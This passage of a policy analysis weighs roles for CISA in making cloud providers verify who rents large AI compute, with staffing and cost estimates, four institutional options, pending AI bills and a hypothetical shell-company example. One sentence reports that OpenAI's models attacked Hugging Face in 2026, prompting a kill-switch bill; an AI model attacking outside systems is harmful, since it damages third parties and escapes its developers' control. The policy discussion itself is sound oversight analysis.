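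Mullin told critics at the November hearing that CISA has "not missed a mission". He is in a position to know about failures that outsiders cannot see, but his claim is hard to test without a list of missions. Walkinshaw asked why the agency needed hundreds more people if the claim was true. A former acting director of CISA has admitted that the cuts "limited CISA's ability to fully support national security imperatives". That is stronger evidence than a complaint from the opposition, though the former director did not identify which work suffered.

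Walkinshaw raised his concerns after a week of outages that grounded flights and disrupted banking and email. The outages reveal little about CISA. Federal officials had shared no evidence of a cyberattack, and transportation officials linked the halt in flights to work to replace old equipment. Many of the other outages seemed to come from organizations rushing to fix flaws that AI tools had found.

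The drop in chemical plant assessments and alerts suggests that CISA's routine services and outside contacts have suffered. By May 2026, the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. But it has helped launch Gold Eagle and finished its draft of the incident rule, so it can evidently still complete work that its leaders prioritize.

CISA did not always get good results when it had more staff, either. Traffic in its automated sharing service collapsed long before the cuts, and the inspector general blamed the cloud directive's poor results on CISA's weak enforcement powers, not its staffing.

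CISA plans to review its services over the next year, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the agency publishes its response times and completed work, outsiders could judge the effect of the cuts much better than they can from staff numbers.

### A rough estimate for a customer verification office

One starting point is CFATS, whose staff regulated about 3,200 high-risk plants. CISA still had 214 people working on chemical security in September 2024, or about one for every 15 plants.

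At the same ratio, an office overseeing 50 large compute providers would need only three or four people, which is clearly too few. A cloud company with data centers in many states is much harder to inspect than a chemical plant, and the office would need lawyers, analysts and secure computers however few companies it covered. The following estimate for a narrow scheme instead adds up the staff needed for each task, using workloads that are assumed rather than forecast.

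| Task | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing providers | 50 providers, each visited yearly by three people for six weeks | 20 |
| Reading routine reports | 1,000 a year, three working days each | 14 |
| Investigating difficult cases | 100 a year, 15 extra days each | 7 |
| Rules, legal work and the technical threshold | A small permanent team | 15 |
| Running and protecting the database | Cover for nights and weekends | 12 |
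| Management and support | About a tenth of the office | 7 |
| Total | | 75 |

The number of reports is the weakest assumption. If providers sent 3,000 a year, with the same share of difficult cases, the office would need about 40 more people. A broad scheme like the 2024 Commerce draft, which might cover up to 1,837 companies, would need about 120 people at the CFATS ratio, or perhaps 180 including analysts for the training reports.

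The 2026 request valued the remaining chemical security work at $40 million for 224 positions, or about $180,000 each. At that rate, 75 people would cost around $13 million a year. FinCEN's budget is about $650,000 per funded employee, partly because it runs large databases. At FinCEN's rate, the same 75 people would cost almost $50 million a year. The true cost is probably between the two.

An office of 75 would be small compared with CISA's total staff of 2,200, but larger than either the risk management or the stakeholder engagement division would have been under the 2026 request. Mullin has promised 600 hires, eight times as many as the office would need. CISA could staff part of it with former chemical inspectors, if enough of them were willing to return. It would have to find most of the ownership investigators and AI specialists elsewhere, and then wait for their security clearances.

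## Possible roles for CISA: regulator, receiver of reports or technical adviser

The government could give CISA all of the work of overseeing compute customers, part of it, or none. There are four main options:

- CISA writes the customer verification rule and enforces it.
- Compute providers report their customers to CISA, and another body enforces the duty.
- CISA writes security requirements, and another body makes them binding.
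- CISA has no formal part.

The other body would most likely be Commerce, which wrote the 2024 draft and enforces export controls.

### CISA writes and enforces the rule

The best argument for this option is that one agency would handle a case from start to finish. CISA staff could read a provider's report, check the customer's internet addresses against addresses that hackers have used, inspect the provider and fine it, without waiting for another department. CISA also has some experience of such work from years of inspecting chemical plants.

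Some members of Congress have already proposed giving CISA similar powers over AI companies. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add the shutdown power to the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs CISA, and the secretary of homeland security would use most of the new powers "acting through the Director" of the agency. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) instead describes the shutdown power as one for the Department of Homeland Security.

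The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. They would have to be able to cut off users or shut the system down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the secretary could order a shutdown, and CISA would check that the company had obeyed, visiting it if necessary. CISA could also subpoena documents and testimony. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

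The AI Kill Switch Act would not require anyone to identify the customers who rent chips, but a customer verification law could copy its provisions for subpoenas, inspections and fines. Congress would have to add a duty to find out who owns a large customer, and an exception to the privacy law that generally stops cloud companies from giving customer records to the government. Congress would also have to fund the work, because the bill authorizes no money. A narrow scheme with 50 providers might need about 75 people, at a cost of $13 million to $50 million a year.

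The bill also shows how this option could fail. It would give CISA 90 days to issue its first rules, although the agency still hasn't finished its incident-reporting rule. It also relies on the director, a post with no permanent holder.

A less visible danger is that CISA would concentrate on cybersecurity, which it knows best. Its inspectors might approve a provider with excellent login security and complete records even though a shell company held the provider's largest account. Providers might also tell CISA less about their weaknesses once it could fine them.

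### CISA receives the reports and another body enforces

CISA is preparing to receive about 26,000 cyber incident reports a year, and a narrow customer verification scheme might add only 1,000 more. CISA could use some of the same software and security for both kinds of report, and could check each customer's internet addresses against its records of attacks. Providers might also be more candid with CISA because another agency would impose the fines.

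Congress would need to allow providers to send the reports and say what CISA may do with them. It could not copy the incident-reporting law unchanged, because that law does not let the government use reports to enforce export controls. With that limit, CISA could learn that a Chinese company was behind a large rental but be unable to tell the officials responsible for stopping it. About 30 of the 75 people would read the reports and run the database, at a cost of $5 million to $20 million a year. The rest would work for the enforcing agency.

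The main weakness is that CISA would have the reports but no power to act on them, and the enforcing agency would see a case only after CISA had forwarded it. If CISA's staff did not understand company ownership, they might forward the wrong cases. The enforcing agency would also need access to the whole collection to know which providers had filed nothing, so it might as well receive the reports itself.

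Treasury's FinCEN would be a strong rival for this role, since it already collects confidential reports from banks about their customers.

Congress has not decided where reports about AI should go. A month before the kill switch bill, Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to Commerce within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. He then co-sponsored the kill switch bill, which would send incident reports to Homeland Security.

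### CISA writes security requirements and another body makes them binding

The government has used this arrangement since 2025 to protect Americans' personal data. In February 2024, President Biden ordered the Justice Department to restrict business deals that could give hostile countries access to large amounts of such data. According to the department, the resulting rule covers six "countries of concern", including China, and people or companies under their control.

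The Justice Department bans some deals completely. It allows others, including many employment, investment and procurement deals, only if the American company meets CISA's security requirements, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ finalizes rule restricting sensitive data transfers to countries of concern*. For example, an American health insurer could hire a Chinese-owned software company to maintain a system containing millions of patient records if the insurer protected the system as CISA requires, so that the contractor could not access the records.

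The Justice Department decides which countries, data and deals its rule covers, and CISA decides what protection is good enough. The rule incorporates CISA's requirements by reference, which gives them legal force, and the department enforces them.

#### How CISA wrote the requirements

The two agencies published their drafts together in October 2024. Justice issued its final rule on December 26, and CISA followed on January 3, 2025, about ten months after Biden's order. CISA had received only 24 comments, compared with hundreds on its incident-reporting proposal. CISA's job was much smaller this time, because Justice decided who was covered and how to punish violations.

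CISA's *Notice of Availability of Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025) describes how it responded to the comments. Many companies thought the requirements strong enough but too rigid, so CISA relaxed several of them:

- Companies need to keep a list of their equipment only as far as is practicable, and can leave out a type of hardware address that is sometimes impossible to record in the cloud.
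- They have more freedom to decide how quickly to fix flaws, as long as they put critical systems first.
- They must cut off a departing employee's access "promptly" instead of "immediately".

CISA rejected a request that mattered more to industry, which was to accept compliance with other agencies' cybersecurity rules. It replied that those rules had different purposes and that the other agencies could change them later. The refusal makes sense for security, but it adds another set of requirements for companies that already have several.

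#### How the data rule has worked

The rule, which President Biden had ordered and the Trump administration kept, took effect on April 8, 2025. The Justice Department promised not to pursue violations for the first 90 days, a pause that ended on July 8, according to Mondaq's *Protecting America's data from adversaries*. Duties to investigate business partners, hire auditors and file annual reports began in October.

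Companies with restricted deals involving cloud services must file those annual reports, and anyone who turns down a prohibited deal with a data broker must tell the Justice Department within 14 days, as McCarter & English's *DOJ launches new data security program* explains. Violators risk severe civil and criminal penalties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ’s Data Security Program*.

There is little public evidence of how well companies comply. The program's web page, the Department of Justice's *Data Security*, has a compliance guide and answers to common questions, but no list of penalties or compliance figures. The precedent is therefore better evidence that CISA can write requirements than that the requirements work. CISA produced binding requirements for private companies in under a year and listened to technical objections, and the new administration left the requirements in place.

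#### Using the same method for compute providers

CISA could write requirements for how providers protect identity documents, keep login records and detect when someone other than the approved customer is using an account. It could also set standards for how customers guard their model weights. Commerce would then incorporate both into its own rule. This option best fits CISA's skills and would need only about 10 to 15 CISA staff, at roughly $2 million to $10 million a year.

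The president might be able to order the scheme without a new law. The Justice Department's data rule and the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule both rely on his emergency economic powers. But those powers concern foreign threats, so Congress would probably have to act before the scheme could cover purely American customers. Congress might also have to settle whether a presidential order can make cloud companies disclose customer records that the privacy law protects.

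The biggest risk is that Commerce never finishes its half of the scheme. Justice finished its rule within ten months, but Commerce has not finished its own in nearly six years, and CISA's requirements would bind nobody until it does. Even a finished scheme could have detailed rules on storing a customer's passport but vague ones on finding out who owns the company. Under the data rule, too, companies and Justice, not CISA, determine whether a business partner is under foreign control.

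### CISA has no formal part

Commerce, where Egan and Heim wanted to put the scheme, could run it without CISA. It could build on its 2024 draft and its November export-control rule, and it can act quickly against AI companies. In June 2026 it used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA could then use its new hires for its existing work.

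*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious AI proposals in Congress, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What is known of CISA's part |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July and since revised | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | None in the July summary |
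| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | None in the sponsors' announcement |
| MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 | Adam Schiff | Regulator in Commerce; no role for CISA reported |

The final texts could still call for Commerce to consult CISA. On November 19, Beyer said the SAFE AI sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

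The July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave CISA less scope to act than it has now. The Secretary of Commerce would be the only federal official who could restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophe, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to decide which department was in charge.

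An earlier and broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, gave CISA a role. The agency would have made grants to developers of important open-source software to help them repair flaws. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have overseen AI companies, with $300 million over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The sponsors evidently saw CISA as a source of help with software security rather than as a regulator.

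These proposals mainly regulate AI developers, so putting the regulator in Commerce would not by itself make compute providers check their customers. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress was more relevant because it would have put advanced AI models, chips and infrastructure as a service under a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office.

For a narrow scheme, Commerce would need about 75 people, as CISA would, though it could draw on its export-control staff. It could also start from its emergency powers and existing draft, but the same legal doubts about American customers and private records would apply.

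A new office in Commerce could fail too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes its new under secretary in a single line of the definitions. That official would have 180 days to write several sets of regulations, and would also receive the companies' reports. A new office with few staff might be no faster than CISA.

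Without CISA, Commerce might also miss a connection between a customer and an earlier attack. Commerce could ask CISA informally, but CISA might take days to answer, or might not be allowed to share what companies had told it in confidence.

### What industry has asked for

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to the 2024 draft as a whole. Voci (2024), its vice president for cyber policy, urged the government to revise or rescind the order behind the identity checks. He argued that hackers lie about who they are, pay with prepaid cards and take over other people's accounts. He added that small providers would have to build compliance teams, and that European customers might leave for providers that don't have to check identities.

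The Chamber preferred "abuse deterrence programs", in which providers look for suspicious behavior on their networks. The 2024 draft already let Commerce exempt providers with good programs from the identity checks. The Chamber wanted a clear route to that exemption, based on best practices that CISA, NIST, the Justice Department and White House cyber officials would develop with industry. CISA would therefore have been one of several advisers, with no enforcement role.

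This would help against hackers, but not much against a customer who quietly trains a model.

If Commerce insisted on training reports, the Chamber wanted them to cover only customers from certain countries who used a large amount of computation on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as 10^26 operations in three months. Providers would report the amount of computation and the type of equipment, but not how customers train or protect their models, which providers often cannot see. That objection is reasonable, but leaving out those details would remove the part of the report that CISA is best able to judge.

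A bill that the AI developer Anthropic drafted would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop an AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The bill concerns dangerous models rather than cloud customers, but it is another sign that few support giving CISA a lead role.

### A worked example: Larkfield Analytics

Suppose a company, Larkfield Analytics, registers in Delaware and six weeks later asks an American cloud company for 5,000 advanced AI chips for 90 days. It says it wants to analyze satellite images. Its only shareholder is a holding company abroad, controlled by a foreign AI developer that wants to train a model in secret.

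If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, the cluster could complete about 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at full speed. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the rental would cost about $32 million.

#### Under present law

The provider will want to know whether Larkfield can pay, but no general rule makes it find out who is behind the holding company. Commerce's November rule may not help, since Commerce aimed it at data centers overseas. If the provider has doubts, it can turn the customer away, but it generally can't give the customer's records to CISA just because the order looks odd.

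CISA would probably never hear of Larkfield, and even if it did, its subpoena power would not apply. Unless somebody used the account for an attack, the developer would finish its model and close the account.

#### Why the threshold comes first

Many of the thresholds in current proposals would miss this customer, whichever agency was in charge.

| Test | Threshold | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's interim test and the Chamber's suggestion | 10^26 operations | At most 3.9 × 10^25 |
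| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing power, and $500 million in yearly revenue | About $32 million, and no revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, advanced models | More than 10^26 operations | At most 3.9 × 10^25, if it trains from scratch |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | An advanced model, $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years | Far below, on its own |

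To reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, Larkfield would need about 12,900 chips. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it could also reach that total by adding to an existing model, because the original training counts. The bill also combines the revenue and spending of related companies, so a large parent could bring Larkfield over the registration threshold, though this rule works only if someone knows who the parent is.

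The four options will make a difference only if the scheme has a lower threshold. Suppose providers must verify and report anyone who rents more than 1,000 advanced chips at once, with the 15-day deadlines from the 2024 draft.

#### With CISA as regulator

The provider would have to ask Larkfield who owns it. If Larkfield refused to say, the provider would have to turn the company away, and the plan would fail before any computing began. This may be the most useful effect of any such rule, and it does not depend on which agency enforces the rule.

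A determined developer would instead pay somebody to pose as the owner. The provider checks that person's passport, accepts the order and sends its report to CISA on day 15. CISA finds no match for Larkfield's internet addresses, because the company hasn't attacked anyone. But CISA notices that a six-week-old company is spending $32 million. It questions the provider, which answers by day 30, and then asks Treasury to trace the money. If that takes three weeks, CISA learns about the foreign developer on day 51, with 39 days of the rental left.

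It would then need the power to stop the work immediately, because the 2024 draft gave providers 180 days to cut off a customer, which is twice the length of the whole rental.

#### With CISA receiving the reports

The same report reaches CISA on day 15. CISA takes a week to check the addresses and forward the case to Commerce, which sends its questions and asks Treasury for help. The answer now comes on day 58, leaving 32 days. If CISA's staff decide the case is not worth forwarding because the company has no link to hacking, no answer comes.

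#### With CISA writing the security requirements

The report goes directly to Commerce, so CISA might never learn Larkfield's name. But the provider has kept the login records that CISA requires. They show that everyone who manages the chips connects from one foreign city, although Larkfield claims its engineers are in Delaware. That gives Commerce a reason to investigate further and perhaps a clue to the owner. Treasury still has to trace the money, so Commerce gets its answer around day 51.

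#### With no formal part for CISA

Commerce could reach the same answer by the same day. But Commerce would depend more on the provider's logging habits, because a provider with poor login records would have no foreign city to report. Commerce could ask CISA about the internet addresses, but in this case CISA would have nothing to add.

If Larkfield's owner had instead been a hacking group that had used the same addresses before, CISA, as regulator or receiver of the reports, might have recognized it on day 15. Under the other two options, CISA would have had that chance only if Commerce had thought to ask it.

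### The four arrangements against the overseer's tasks

The comparison assumes a narrow scheme with 50 providers, and that Commerce is the other body.

| | CISA as regulator | CISA receives reports | CISA writes security requirements | No part for CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a binding rule | CISA, probably slowly unless Congress settles the main choices | Commerce | Commerce, with CISA's technical requirements | Commerce, whose draft is still unfinished |
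| Receive and protect customer data | CISA, alongside its incident reports | CISA | Commerce; CISA sets the security standard for providers | Commerce |
| Judge which customers matter | CISA, with Treasury's help on ownership | CISA sorts the cases, Commerce and Treasury investigate | Commerce and Treasury | Commerce and Treasury, with less threat data |
| Check compliance | CISA, after hiring inspectors | Commerce, if it can see CISA's reports | Commerce, with technical advice from CISA | Commerce |
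| Punish breaches | CISA, with new powers | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce |
| Act quickly | No handover, but few staff to spare | A handover in every case | No handover | No handover |
| New law | A full statute | A law on receiving and sharing reports | Perhaps none for foreign customers | Perhaps none for foreign customers |
| Staff at CISA | About 75 | About 30 | 10 to 15 | None |
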